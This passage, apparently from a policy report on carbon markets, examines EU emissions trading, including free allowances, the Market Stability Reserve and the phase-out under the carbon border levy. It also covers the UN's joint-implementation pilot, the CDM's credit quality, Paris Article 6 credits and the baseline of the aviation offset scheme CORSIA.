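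This made free allowances for power companies hard to defend. Power companies could not plausibly threaten to move abroad, because most electricity has to come from plants on the same or a neighboring grid. Countries with many coal plants and regulated electricity prices, above all Poland, resisted the most. Where regulators had kept the cost of allowances out of household bills, auctioning would raise those bills. The 2009 reform let lower-income members keep giving power plants some free allowances if the companies invested in modernization. This exception was meant to end by 2020, but legislators later extended it.

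Elsewhere, power companies have had to buy their allowances since 2013, eight years after the market opened. *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (Bruegel, 2026) reports that emissions from the energy sector fell by nearly 30 percent between 2013 and 2022, while industrial emissions fell by less than 9 percent. The comparison makes auctioning look more effective than it was, because power companies also had subsidized wind and solar power and could switch from coal to gas, whereas steelworks have fewer easy ways to cut emissions.

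Manufacturers also made windfall profits. Bruegel, an economic policy institute in Brussels, cites an estimate of €26 billion to €46 billion for 15 sectors between 2008 and 2019, most of it in steelmaking and oil refining. Some firms received more allowances than they needed and sold the rest. Some bought cheap offset credits from projects abroad, handed those in, and kept or sold their free allowances. Others added the value of their free allowances to their prices, as power companies had. This last practice matters most for policy, because manufacturers had asked for free allowances on the grounds that foreign competition kept them from passing on costs.

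### A surplus that did not expire

From 2008, companies could bank allowances for later periods. This fixed the flaw that had driven the trial price to zero, but it also meant any surplus would carry over. The recession that began in 2008 soon created a surplus, because the cap was fixed for five years while factories cut production. These rounded figures, in billions, show how large it grew.

| 2008 to 2012 | Billion |
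|---|---|
| Allowances under the cap | 10.4 |
| Emissions | 9.7 |
| Offset credits that companies handed in instead of allowances | 1.1 |
| Allowances left over | 1.8 |

The recession and the cap together account for only 0.7 billion of the surplus. The rest came from offset credits, because each credit a company handed in left it with a spare allowance. Governments had set the limits on credits before the recession, when they expected allowances to be scarce.

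By the end of 2013 the surplus was about 2.1 billion allowances, more than the covered plants emitted in a year. The price fell to about €3 in April 2013 and stayed in single digits until 2017. It never reached zero, because a spare allowance could still be used ten years later, but at €5 a steelmaker had little reason to replace a furnace.

The Commission first proposed to postpone the auction of 900 million allowances. The Parliament rejected this in April 2013, which caused the allowance price to fall to €3, but accepted a revised version in July. Postponement only moved the surplus to a later date, so in 2015 the EU agreed on a permanent mechanism, the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Poland challenged the reserve in court and lost in 2018.

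Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, meaning those that companies hold beyond what they have needed for their emissions. If the total is above 833 million, governments auction fewer allowances over the following year and the difference goes into the reserve. Under current rules, the reserve takes 24 percent of the total when the surplus is large. If the total is only slightly above 833 million, it takes just the excess over 833 million, so that a small change in the count doesn't suddenly remove 200 million allowances. If fewer than 400 million are in circulation, the reserve releases 100 million.

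If 1,500 million allowances are in circulation and each year's new allowances would otherwise match that year's emissions, the reserve takes 360 million in the first year, 274 million in the second and the last 33 million in the third. In July 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the rate to 12 percent from 2028. At that rate, with the thresholds held fixed, removing the same surplus would take five years. The total at which the full rate starts would also change, to 947 million according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). At that level, 12 percent of the total equals the excess over 833 million (833 ÷ 0.88).

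Since 2023, the EU has cancelled allowances held in the reserve above a ceiling, which is now 400 million. Governments count more than 3 billion allowances cancelled this way, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). That is about one and a half times what the trial's plants emitted in 2005. The trial's surplus expired automatically, but the EU did not start cancelling the later surplus until 2023, about 14 years after the recession, and had to pass a new law over determined opposition.

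Between 2017 and 2021 the allowance price rose tenfold, to more than €80. Some of the rise came before the reserve had taken in any allowances, so traders were probably reacting to the reform itself. Bruegel cites research by Sitarz and colleagues that attributes part of the increase to companies looking further ahead. The EU also tightened its 2030 climate target in these years, and gas became expensive in 2021, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the reserve caused.

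With prices high, governments have come to see the reserve as a stock to draw on. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. In September the governments agreed on a milder version. Cancellation would stop until the end of 2030 and then apply only above 800 million allowances. They planned to settle this with the Parliament by the end of the year.

### Free allowances for industry, from the trial to 2026

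In the trial, a factory's free allowances depended mainly on its past emissions, which may have tempted some firms to keep emitting, as Anderson and Di Maria suspected. From 2013 the EU used benchmarks instead. For each of about 50 products, the Commission set a number of free allowances per tonne of output, based on the most efficient tenth of European plants in 2007 and 2008. A plant's allocation was roughly

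free allowances = benchmark × past output × share for its sector.

The benchmark for ordinary cement clinker was 0.766 allowances per tonne. Ignoring a small reduction that kept the total within the cap, a plant that had made a million tonnes of clinker a year and qualified for the full share received 766,000 allowances. It had to buy 84,000 more if it emitted 850,000 tonnes, and could sell 16,000 if it cut its emissions to 750,000 tonnes. A plant's emissions no longer affected its allocation, which removed the incentive that had worried Anderson and Di Maria.

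Some benchmarks discouraged larger changes in production. A steelmaker received 1.328 allowances for each tonne of iron from a blast furnace, but only 0.283 for each tonne of ordinary steel from an electric furnace. A company that replaced a blast furnace with an electric one would lose most of its free allowances. The formula also relied partly on data from the trial, because past output usually meant output between 2005 and 2008.

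The share for each sector depended on the risk of carbon leakage, the movement of production to countries with weaker climate rules. Sectors that the Commission did not consider at risk received 80 percent of the formula's amount in 2013, falling to 30 percent in 2020, and the directive set a target of zero in 2027. Sectors at risk received 100 percent, with no end date. The Commission defined risk so broadly that free allowances covered more than 90 percent of industrial emissions, according to figures from the EU's auditors that Bruegel cites, so the planned reduction affected very little. In 2018 legislators moved the 2027 target to 2030.

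In 2023, when the EU adopted the carbon border adjustment mechanism, it first set an end date for free allowances to industries at risk. The mechanism is a levy on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertilizer. If importers pay the same carbon price as European producers, the producers no longer need free allowances to compete at home. The law therefore gradually reduces the free share for these sectors from 2026, reaching zero in 2034. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions.

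The levy does not help European steelmakers that export, because they pay for carbon at home and compete abroad with producers that don't. This is the strongest argument for keeping some free allowances. Bruegel acknowledges the problem but objects that firms selling in Europe would benefit from both the levy and the free allowances.

The first reductions took effect in 2026, when energy was expensive after Russia's war against Ukraine and the conflict in the Middle East. In March, ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the carbon market an "existential risk" to key industries. Italy had earlier asked the EU to suspend it. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries later urged the Commission not to weaken it. In June, governments approved new benchmarks for 2026 to 2030 that reduced some allocations, but only after the Commission had promised more free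 allowances (Makuch 2026, *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*).

On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed giving back, from 2028, 15 percent of the free allowances that the border levy was due to replace. Free allocation would end in 2038 instead of 2034. Eurometal's *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk*, written for steel traders, lists the figures below. They show free allocation for sectors under the levy as a percentage of what the benchmarks alone would provide.

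| Year | Current law | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| 2028 | 90 | 91.5 |
| 2030 | 51.5 | 59 |
| 2032 | 26.5 | 37.5 |
| 2033 | 14 | 27 |
| 2034 to 2037 | 0 | 15 |
| 2038 | 0 | 0 |

In 2030, for example, current law cuts free allowances by 48.5 percentage points, leaving 51.5. Giving back 15 percent of the cut would add about 7.5 points. At a price of €80, the cement plant in the earlier example would receive free allowances worth about €9 million a year from 2034 to 2037, instead of none under current law. Sectors outside the levy would keep their free allowances until 2040.

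The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would require companies, from 2031, to submit an investment plan to receive 80 percent of their free allowances and to prove that they had cut emissions to receive the other 20 percent. According to the proposal, the EU has given away allowances worth €255 billion since 2013, almost as much as the €270 billion it raised from auctions. The Commission concedes that free allocation has "not been conducive to driving transformational change" in industries such as steel, cement and chemicals, although it also blames the wider regulatory framework. A company that receives free allowances for nearly all the steel it makes can sell ordinary steel without charging for the carbon, so a competitor that has invested in cleaner steel struggles to recover the extra cost.

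The conditions became the main dispute between governments when their ministers met in Dublin a week later, according to diplomats quoted in Makuch's *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (2026). A smaller law moved faster, and on 12 November governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed on about 121 million extra free allowances for 2026 to 2030, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). The EU had withheld 28 million of these because plants had not met conditions such as energy audits.

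Peter Liese, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party who leads the Parliament's work on the reform, reached a compromise with the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Greens in early December. It would reduce the cap faster than the Commission proposed, but add 225 million free allowances and soften the investment conditions. *Ny fase i forhandlingene om klimakvoter*, a report by the Norwegian climate news site Energi og Klima, describes a letter in which 60 members of Liese's own party, from France, Italy, Spain and Poland, rejected the compromise as a threat to industry.

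The Parliament's Environment Committee approved a deal on 7 December. According to the campaign group CAN Europe, in *Reaction* (2026), it combined slightly tougher emissions cuts with significantly more free allowances than the Commission had proposed. Euronews reported in *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) that the centre-right rebellion continued. Environment ministers were to meet on 11 December, and EU leaders wanted a final agreement by the end of March 2027. The exact end date was still open, but both the Commission's proposal and the Parliament's compromise would have given industry at least as many free allowances as current law.

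### Was it the trial, or would industry have won anyway?

Industry still receives free allowances 21 years after the trial began, but this alone does not show that the trial locked them in. Lock-in is a plausible explanation, since a temporary scheme gave companies a valuable asset and they organized to keep it. Manufacturers with foreign competitors, though, would have asked for protection from any carbon price, whenever it began. If that pressure is constant, free allocation could have survived to 2026 even without a trial.

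Free allocation may not have been a mistake, since without it the EU might have had no carbon market in 2005. On this view, the EU won industry's consent by giving away allowances worth a lot of money, but failed to agree on when it would stop.

The power sector is the best case for separating lock-in from steady pressure, because one was present there without the other. Power companies took part in the same trial, received free allowances under the same rules, and had more to lose than any other industry. They still lost their free allowances in most of the EU after eight years, apparently because they could pass on the cost and could not credibly threaten to leave. Receiving free allowances in a trial was therefore not enough to secure them.

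In two American carbon markets that began without a formal trial, the use of free allowances also varied with the type of industry. California gave free allowances to manufacturers, and in 2017 its legislature dropped a planned cut and kept them at the full rate until 2030. A group of northeastern states, whose market covers only power plants, has auctioned about 90 percent of its allowances since it started. These cases are not fully independent of Europe's, though, because American officials had watched its windfall profits and its arguments about leakage.

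Sectors that joined the EU market later give a more mixed picture. Airlines were not in the trial, but when they joined in 2012 they at first received about 85 percent of their allowances free. Since 2026 they have had to buy all of them, apart from some support for cleaner fuels. The separate market for road fuel and heating, due to start in 2028, will have no free allocation, as Dwyer notes. The pressure explanation would predict this, because households cannot move their heating abroad. It fits shipping less well, because shipping companies got no free allowances when they joined in 2024, although ships can avoid some of the cost by stopping at ports outside the EU. Steelmakers had an existing allocation to defend and shipping companies did not, so their different treatment is what one would expect if early free allocation does make a difference.

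A more precise test would compare similar factories whose governments gave them different allocations during the trial. Lithuania, for example, was generous to its plants and Britain was strict. If the trial created lasting claims, plants with generous allocations should have kept receiving more than their rivals. The generous allocations did not last, because the Commission cut the national totals for 2008 and common benchmarks ended national differences in 2013. The trial could still have shaped politics if the companies that gained most from it later lobbied hardest against reductions. Comparing companies' trial allocations with their later submissions to EU consultations, while allowing for how much they trade and emit, would show whether they did.

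Industry probably kept its free allowances mostly because of foreign competition. The trial contributed mainly by making free allocation the starting point, so anyone who wanted to reduce it needed a majority in the Parliament and among governments. The fixed end dates have since become negotiable, and legislators have already postponed one.

Such delays also hurt companies that planned around the original dates. CAN Europe reports that six European steelmakers, which are together investing more than €10 billion in low-emission steel, have asked the EU not to depress the carbon price artificially. Their new plants will struggle to compete with old blast furnaces if carbon stays cheap or free. In the trial, too few companies lost out by investing early to change the rules. There are now enough to form a lobby for a high carbon price, but they have so far won less in the 2026 negotiations than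 the companies asking for delay.

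## The climate convention's pilot for joint projects and the credit market that followed

Many of the spare allowances that depressed Europe's carbon price after 2008 existed because companies had handed in offset credits instead, mainly from Kyoto Protocol projects in China, India, Ukraine and Russia. Projects of this kind had also gone through a trial. From 1995, one country could pay for an emission cut in another and report the result, but nobody earned a credit for it. Officials learned a lot about running such projects, but they could not learn how people would behave once a reported tonne was worth money.

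### Why the pilot gave no credits

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and avoiding one is often cheaper in a poor country than in a rich one. In the early 1990s some governments therefore wanted rich countries to be able to pay for emission cuts abroad and count them as their own. Negotiators called this joint implementation. The 1992 UN climate convention allowed it between industrialized countries but left open whether developing countries could take part.

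Many developing countries distrusted the idea. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks, they feared that rich countries would use it to avoid cutting emissions at home, and that project money would replace the funding the convention had promised them. They called it "trees for smoke". At the convention's first conference, in Berlin in spring 1995, Cameroon's delegate said that even backing a pilot would seem like endorsing something nobody understood. Costa Rica and several other Latin American countries were keener, because they hoped for investment in forests and renewable energy. India would accept a pilot if the text explicitly ruled out credits. The United States held out for credits during the pilot.

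An earlier United Nations paper had given negotiators the choice of agreeing on a complete scheme before Berlin or starting with a pilot. They chose the pilot and named it Activities Implemented Jointly. Participation was voluntary, and each project needed approval from every government involved. Projects had to bring cuts that would not have happened otherwise, and their funding had to be additional to existing aid. Under the decision, published by the UNFCCC, the convention's secretariat, "no credits shall accrue to any Party" for reductions made during the pilot. By the end of the decade, governments were to decide what came next.

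This was stricter than the separation rule in the EU's trial, where allowances had a price until they expired, because the convention's pilot left nothing to carry over.

### What 122 projects produced

UNFCCC's *Issues to be addressed in the review of the pilot phase* (1999) analysed the 122 projects reported to the secretariat by September 1999. Eleven countries had invested in projects and 33 had hosted them. About two thirds of the projects were in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, including 24 in Latvia and 20 in Estonia. Latin America and the Caribbean had 29, Asia and the Pacific nine, and Africa five.

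Most of the pilot's projects were small energy projects, such as converting a town's heating boiler to wood chips. The total expected reduction over the projects' lifetimes was 206 million tonnes, and twelve forest projects accounted for 65 percent of it. Governments had reported only 1 or 2 percent of the expected total, mostly because the projects had barely started.

Governments reported through a common form, the uniform reporting format, adopted in March 1997. It had fields for a project's participants, cost, lifetime and stage, and for emissions with and without the project. Its terms were poorly defined, and some governments described a project as "completed" when it still had years to run. Governments also calculated costs in different ways, and few gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation. Most described their baseline in a few words without any data. Independent auditors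 had checked two of the 122 projects.

Funding was the larger problem. Private investors had funded 8 percent of the projects on their own, while public money from the investing country had funded 66 percent. Governments told the secretariat that private investment was low because companies had no legal duty to limit their emissions, the reductions earned no credits, and nobody knew whether a later treaty would recognize the projects. In *The AIJ pilot phase as laboratory for CDM and JI*, Michaelowa (2002) counted about 150 projects after six years and found that many were only partly implemented because they lacked finance, mainly because the reductions earned no credits. Most of those that went ahead were profitable anyway or had an investment subsidy.

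Projects also took longer to arrange than planned. The Netherlands screened 79 proposals between 1996 and 2000 and kept 26. By February 2002, three were complete, according to the Dutch paper in UNFCCC's *Submissions from Parties on their experience with the pilot phase* (2002).

The pilot gave no credits, so Costa Rica issued its own certificates for carbon stored in its forests and hired outside inspectors to verify them. It sold Norway certificates for 200,000 tonnes of carbon for $2 million, as it reported in UNFCCC's *Views on the review process of activities implemented jointly* (1999). That is about $2.70 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The certificates did not count towards any obligation, so the buyers were paying for goodwill, for experience, or for the chance that a later treaty would accept them. Norwegian companies paid only $300,000 of the total, and Norway's government paid the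 rest.

### One power plant, two baselines

Suppose a coal-fired power plant emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a foreign company pays to convert it to gas, which cuts its emissions to 60,000. Both figures are clear from the fuel bills. To work out the reduction over the next 15 years, somebody also has to decide what the owner would have done without the foreign money.

The owner might have kept burning coal for all 15 years. But if the boiler was old and a gas pipeline was coming, the owner might have switched to gas after five years without help.

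| Tonnes over 15 years | Baseline: coal throughout | Baseline: gas from year six |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without the project | 1,500,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Emissions with the project | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Reduction | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Value of the credits at €10 each | €6 million | €2 million |

Suppose the owner would have switched in year six, but officials accept the first baseline. The company then receives 600,000 credits for a reduction of 200,000 tonnes. Firms elsewhere buy the credits and emit 600,000 tonnes more than their own limits allow. Global emissions end up 400,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without the credits.

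The pilot's reports contained similar choices about baselines. *Emission baselines for Clean Development Mechanism projects* (Ellis, 1999) compared several reports on heating plants. The report on a Czech plant at Děčín assumed that it would have kept its old fuel for 26 years and eight months, without explaining why. A report on a Slovak plant assumed that it would have switched to gas anyway. The Estonian town of Türi appeared twice, with a 10-year baseline based on the length of the loan and a 15-year baseline based on the life of the equipment. Ellis, who worked at the OECD, thought the length of the baseline was perhaps the most important assumption of all.

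### What the pilot could not test

Nobody can observe a baseline, so an inspector can show that one is implausible but not that it is false. Once credits have a price, the developer, the investor and usually the host country all gain from a higher baseline, according to *Baselines*, part of the 2001 assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

During the pilot, developers gained almost nothing from inflating a baseline. Nobody's income depended on whether Türi's baseline lasted 10 or 15 years, so the gap between the two reports shows how far people can differ when they have no motive to exaggerate. Developers never tried to get an inflated baseline past an auditor, and auditors were never under pressure to accept one.

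The pilot also attracted the wrong projects for testing a credit market. Credits are meant for projects that are slightly unprofitable and go ahead only because of the extra income. The pilot offered no credits, so investors mostly chose projects that were already profitable, and governments subsidized a few others. The pilot therefore included few of the projects whose additionality is hardest to judge. It also had no projects in industrial processes, which later became the largest source of credits.

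The pilot awarded no credits, so it could not show how companies would behave when they could earn them. Under Kyoto, a few chemical plants in Russia could earn credits for destroying waste gases with a very strong warming effect, and destroying the gas cost much less than the credits were worth. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that all of these plants raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying more of it.

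A small number of credits that expired after a few years, like the allowances in the EU's trial, might have exposed such behaviour with little harm. But in 1995 no country had a binding limit against which to use a credit, and India and others would probably have rejected the pilot without the ban on credits, although the ban removed much of what the pilot could have taught.

### Kyoto came before the review

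UNFCCC's *Synthesis report on activities implemented jointly* (1997), dated 7 October, was the first full synthesis of the pilot's results. It covered 39 projects, 18 of them between Sweden and Latvia. The secretariat warned that most data on costs and reductions were estimates and "not a suitable basis for analysis".

Two months later, in Kyoto, governments created the Clean Development Mechanism, or CDM. Projects in developing countries could earn credits that rich countries could use to meet their new targets. Projects in eastern Europe could earn similar credits under a separate scheme that kept the name joint implementation. The CDM grew out of a Brazilian proposal for a fund for clean projects in poorer countries, financed by penalties on rich countries that missed their targets. Negotiators kept the clean projects but replaced the penalties with a market. The Centre for Science and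 Environment, a research and campaign group in Delhi, complained that the CDM was joint implementation under a new name and that nobody had yet reviewed the pilot.

The Kyoto text required reductions to be real, measurable and additional, but gave no method for establishing this. A year later governments listed about 50 matters to settle before the CDM could start. The secretariat's review of the pilot followed in September 1999, governments agreed on the detailed rules in Marrakesh in November 2001, and the first credits appeared in 2005. The pilot's results therefore came too late to influence the decision to give credits, but early enough to influence the rules for giving them.

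Governments did not close the pilot when the CDM began, and in 2002 Argentina was still arguing to continue it. Governments sent in their last reports in 2006. In December 2012 the UNFCCC secretariat issued a draft decision, *Activities implemented jointly under the pilot phase*, that proposed ending the pilot, and governments adopted it that month in Doha. This was 15 years after the decision the pilot was supposed to inform. Unlike Europe's free allowances, the pilot lasted because so little depended on it that ending it was never urgent.

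### Which lessons reached the rules

Most of the pilot's procedural lessons carried over into the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). In the pilot, countries that set up a dedicated office had attracted more money and steered it better, and the CDM required every host country to name an authority to approve projects. Independent checks, rare in the pilot, became compulsory. A developer had to publish a project document and have an accredited auditor review it before an international board would register the project. An auditor then had to verify the emissions before the board issued any credits. The Marrakesh rules also limited how long a baseline could last. A developer could choose a single period of 10 years, or a seven-year period that could be renewed twice, with the baseline reviewed each time. From 2005, small projects had simpler rules, which addressed complaints about high transaction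 costs in the pilot.

The pilot gave much less help with baselines and additionality. Michaelowa found that it had prompted plenty of research, but that every method had political implications, so governments could not agree quickly on one. Ellis had suggested giving a fixed number of credits for each type of technology, which would have been cheap and predictable but would have credited some plants that investors were going to build anyway. Instead, developers proposed methods for their own kinds of project and the CDM's board approved them one at a time, eventually about 200 in all.

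The resulting market was very different from the trial. The CDM figures below come from *Lessons Learned from the Kyoto Mechanisms for the Article 6.4 Mechanism*, a 2024 study by Schneider, Jung and colleagues for the German Environment Agency.

| | Pilot, 1999 | CDM, to October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 122 | 8,218 |
| Credits | None | 2.3 billion |
| Largest host | Latvia, 20 percent of projects | China, more than half of credits |
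| Africa's share | 4 percent of projects | 4 percent of credits |
| Largest source of reductions | Forests, about 65 percent of the estimate | Industrial waste gases, more than a third of credits |

Just 23 projects produced those industrial credits. The pilot differed from the CDM partly because eastern European countries could not host CDM projects. But the pilot's 43 projects in developing countries also did not resemble the CDM projects that came later, so the pilot was not a good rehearsal. China, which came to dominate the market, had four pilot projects by 2002.

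Joint implementation in eastern Europe had a safeguard that was weak in Russia and Ukraine. For each credit it issued, the host government had to give up one unit of its own Kyoto emissions limit, which gave it a reason to refuse inflated claims. But after the collapse of Soviet industry, Russia and Ukraine had limits far above their actual emissions, so they lost little by giving up units. They could also approve many projects without international review. Together they issued 91 percent of the scheme's 864 million credits. Many were for preventing coal waste heaps from catching fire, a type of project that Schneider and colleagues consider very unlikely to have reduced emissions. For some project types, the emissions that projects claimed added up to more than the whole country had reported.

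### How many of the credits were real

CDM developers could argue that a project was additional by showing that it would lose money without credits, that some barrier stood in its way, or that similar projects were rare in the area. The first two arguments were hard to check because developers knew their own costs and auditors did not. Developers also hired and paid the auditors.

A less obvious flaw in the rarity test was that it left out projects already in the CDM. Suppose a region has 100 wind farms and 80 of them earn credits. The test counts only the other 20, so wind power looks unusual and the next wind farm passes too. If the first 80 would have been built without credits, the test repeats the mistake of passing them.

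In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) assessed the main types of project by asking how much credit income could have mattered to the investor and whether the approved method overstated reductions. They judged that 85 percent of projects, and 73 percent of the potential credit supply from 2013 to 2020, were unlikely to represent reductions that were both additional and not overestimated. They rated only 2 percent of projects and 7 percent of credits as highly likely to meet both conditions. Wind and hydropower did badly because credit income was small compared with construction costs and electricity sales. These ratings are judgments about types of project and do not measure what any particular investor would have done.

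In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how many credits went to projects that would have been built anyway. Using data on 1,350 wind farms in India, they looked for farms with CDM credits that were at least as commercially attractive as farms investors had built without them. Those farms very probably did not need the help, yet they received at least 52 percent of the approved credits. The method catches only the clearest cases, so the true share could be higher. The study covers one technology in one country, though many people had expected the CDM to work well in India's wind sector.

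*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures that did not earn credits. The projects' credits came from the UN schemes and voluntary markets and represented almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued. The paper estimated that less than 16 percent of these credits stood for real reductions. The share was 68 percent for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants, 25 percent for avoided deforestation and 11 percent for cooking stoves. Wind power showed no statistically significant reduction. Researchers have not studied projects at random, so the average for the remaining four fifths of credits could be better or worse.

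Defenders of the CDM have usually cited the investment in its projects. A panel convened by its board reported in 2012 that these projects had brought more than $200 billion to developing countries. That figure doesn't show how much investment the CDM caused, because it includes any wind farms and dams that investors would have built without credits.

The gas projects make a better case. A chemical company has no commercial reason to burn HFC-23, so without credits or a legal requirement the gas escapes. The weak point in these projects was the amount of gas, not whether the company would have destroyed it anyway. Stricter tests also turn away some genuine projects and make the rest more expensive. The CDM did improve. Its board revised many methods, suspended auditors who did poor work, and published project documents and details of its meetings, while public information about joint implementation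 was patchy. Schneider and colleagues recommend keeping the CDM's procedures for registration, auditing and transparency almost unchanged, and tightening the rules on additionality and on how developers calculate reductions. For the most part, the pilot had been able to test the first group of rules but not the second.

### The Paris rules and their first credits

Under Kyoto, developing countries had no emission limits, so a host lost nothing when a project claimed more reductions than it achieved. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country sets a target, and a host that lets another country use a credit must add the tonne it represents back to its own emissions account. A government that sells a doubtful credit must therefore make further cuts of its own, provided its target is tight enough to require them. Joint implementation had the same safeguard, but it failed in Russia and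 Ukraine because their limits were so loose. Schneider and colleagues warn that a host with an ambitious target may sell its cheapest reductions and have only expensive ones left for itself, so they advise approving only projects that the host could not afford alone.

Article 6.2, one of two routes under Article 6 of the agreement, lets countries trade directly with one another, and several began doing so before all the rules were ready. Japan had started its Joint Crediting Mechanism in 2013, partly as a trial of what might follow Kyoto. It sets the baseline below the emissions that officials would normally expect, which leaves a margin for error. Odisha Diary's *India and Japan Adopt Rules of Implementation for Joint Crediting Mechanism* (2026) reports that the two countries adopted their rules for it on 8 June 2026. Switzerland made the first transfer towards a Paris target around the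 start of 2024, for about 1,900 tonnes of emissions that electric buses had saved in Bangkok. Unlike the projects of the 1990s, these early deals involve credits that a buyer can use, so they test how people behave when money depends on the baseline. However, each pair of governments sets its own terms, which makes the results hard to compare.

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement replaces the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) with a central market under a UN body. Governments finished the market's main rules in Baku in 2024, and the body approved the first credits in February 2026, for a South Korean project that gives efficient cooking stoves to households in Myanmar. UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that the project received about 40 percent fewer credits than it would have under the CDM, because the body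 required updated values and more cautious calculations.

If the stoves resemble those in the research by Probst and colleagues, that correction is too small. The new rules issue 60 credits where the old ones would have issued 100, but the average stove project achieved only 11 tonnes of real reductions per 100 credits. That average comes from other projects. Myanmar's may be better, but there is little evidence that it is. Auditors could not visit because of the civil war. They relied on 22 online interviews for a project that has distributed nearly a million stoves, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026). The coalition, which campaigns against carbon offsets, wants the UN to suspend the credits. It also objects that ministries under the military government helped to run the project.

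The South Korean foundation behind the stoves told AFP that its local staff monitor them properly and that the UN had approved remote audits (The Straits Times, *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire*, 2026). Several buyers have withdrawn, including the power company KEPCO, which cited political risk. The UN body plans to consider the complaints in February 2027.

The stove project began under the CDM, and more than 165 other CDM projects are moving into the new market with their host governments' approval. Governments also agreed to let countries count some old CDM credits towards their first Paris targets. The pilot gave no credits and left nothing that anyone could claim, but the CDM left registered projects and unsold credits whose owners wanted them recognized, and the Paris rules accommodated them.

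## Trial periods in which nobody had to pay: aviation offsets and the EU carbon border levy

Much of the demand for credits under the Paris rules should come from airlines. The UN scheme that makes them buy credits began with a pilot from 2021 to 2023, during which the pandemic cut every airline's obligation to zero. The EU's levy on the carbon in imports also began with a trial, from October 2023 to the end of 2025, but the EU had decided in advance to charge nothing during that period. Both trials tested little more than whether companies could report their emissions.

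### How airlines offset their emissions

National targets under the Paris Agreement mostly leave out international flights, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body, handles separately. *CORSIA at a crossroads* (Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas, 2026), written for the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, traces ICAO's scheme partly to a 2008 plan to bring every flight to or from the EU into the EU carbon market. The United States, China, Japan and others protested, and the EU held back to leave room for a global measure. In October 2016 ICAO's members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, or CORSIA. It lets airlines emit any amount but requires them to buy offset credits for their combined emissions above a baseline.

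The scheme has three phases. The table draws on ICAO figures and on *ICAO Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA)*, an overview by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). The last forecast comes from Barata and colleagues.

| Phase | Countries taking part | Baseline | Credits owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021 to 2023 | Volunteers: 88 in 2021, 115 in 2023 | 2019 emissions | None |
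| First phase, 2024 to 2026 | Volunteers: 126 in 2024, 130 in 2026 | 85 percent of 2019 | 55.6 million for 2024 |
| Second phase, 2027 to 2035 | All, with some exemptions | 85 percent of 2019 | 880 to 1,350 million expected |

Governments could choose whether to join the first two phases, but once they had joined, the rules were binding on airlines. A route is covered only if the countries at both ends take part, and every airline that flies it then has the same obligations, wherever the airline is based. Flights between Paris and Beijing will not be covered until China joins in 2027.

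Each year ICAO works out one percentage, the sector growth factor, for all airlines:

growth factor = (this year's emissions on covered routes − baseline) ÷ this year's emissions on covered routes

credits owed = the airline's emissions on covered routes × growth factor

For 2024, ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector’s Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025) puts covered emissions at 361.2 million tonnes and the baseline at 305.5 million, which gives a factor of 15.4 percent. An airline that emitted 2 million tonnes on international flights that year, 1.2 million of them on covered routes, would owe about 185,000 credits. At $13 each, roughly the price in November 2026, these would cost $2.4 million.

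The airline's own growth makes almost no difference to its bill. If it emits one tonne less, it saves about 0.16 of a credit, worth $2. The rest of the saving goes to its competitors, because lower total emissions reduce the percentage for everyone. In the EU carbon market, the same cut would save it a whole allowance.

The original plan would have strengthened the incentive later. *Understanding CORSIA*, an industry fact sheet from Aviation Benefits, shows that an airline's own growth was to determine over 20 percent of its obligation from 2030 and over 70 percent from 2033. In 2022 governments cut the first share to zero and the second to 15 percent.

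### How the pilot lost its obligations

The baseline was originally the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020, and its designers expected 2020 to be an ordinary year. When the pandemic grounded most flights, the average was on course to be about 70 percent of the 2019 level. Airlines would then have had to offset the return to normal traffic as if it were growth.

In spring 2020 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, asked ICAO to use 2019 alone as the baseline. The industry described 2019 as "more representative of a normal year". Environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, objected that airlines would have nothing to offset for years. They also saw no hurry, since ICAO would review the scheme in 2022 and credits for the pilot would not fall due until January 2025.

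The ICAO Council, a group of 36 governments that runs the organization between full assemblies, sided with the airlines in June 2020. It invoked a safeguards clause and dropped 2020 from the pilot's baseline. ICAO's *The 2025 CORSIA periodic review* treats the episode as proof that governments were right to build in safeguards and regular reviews.

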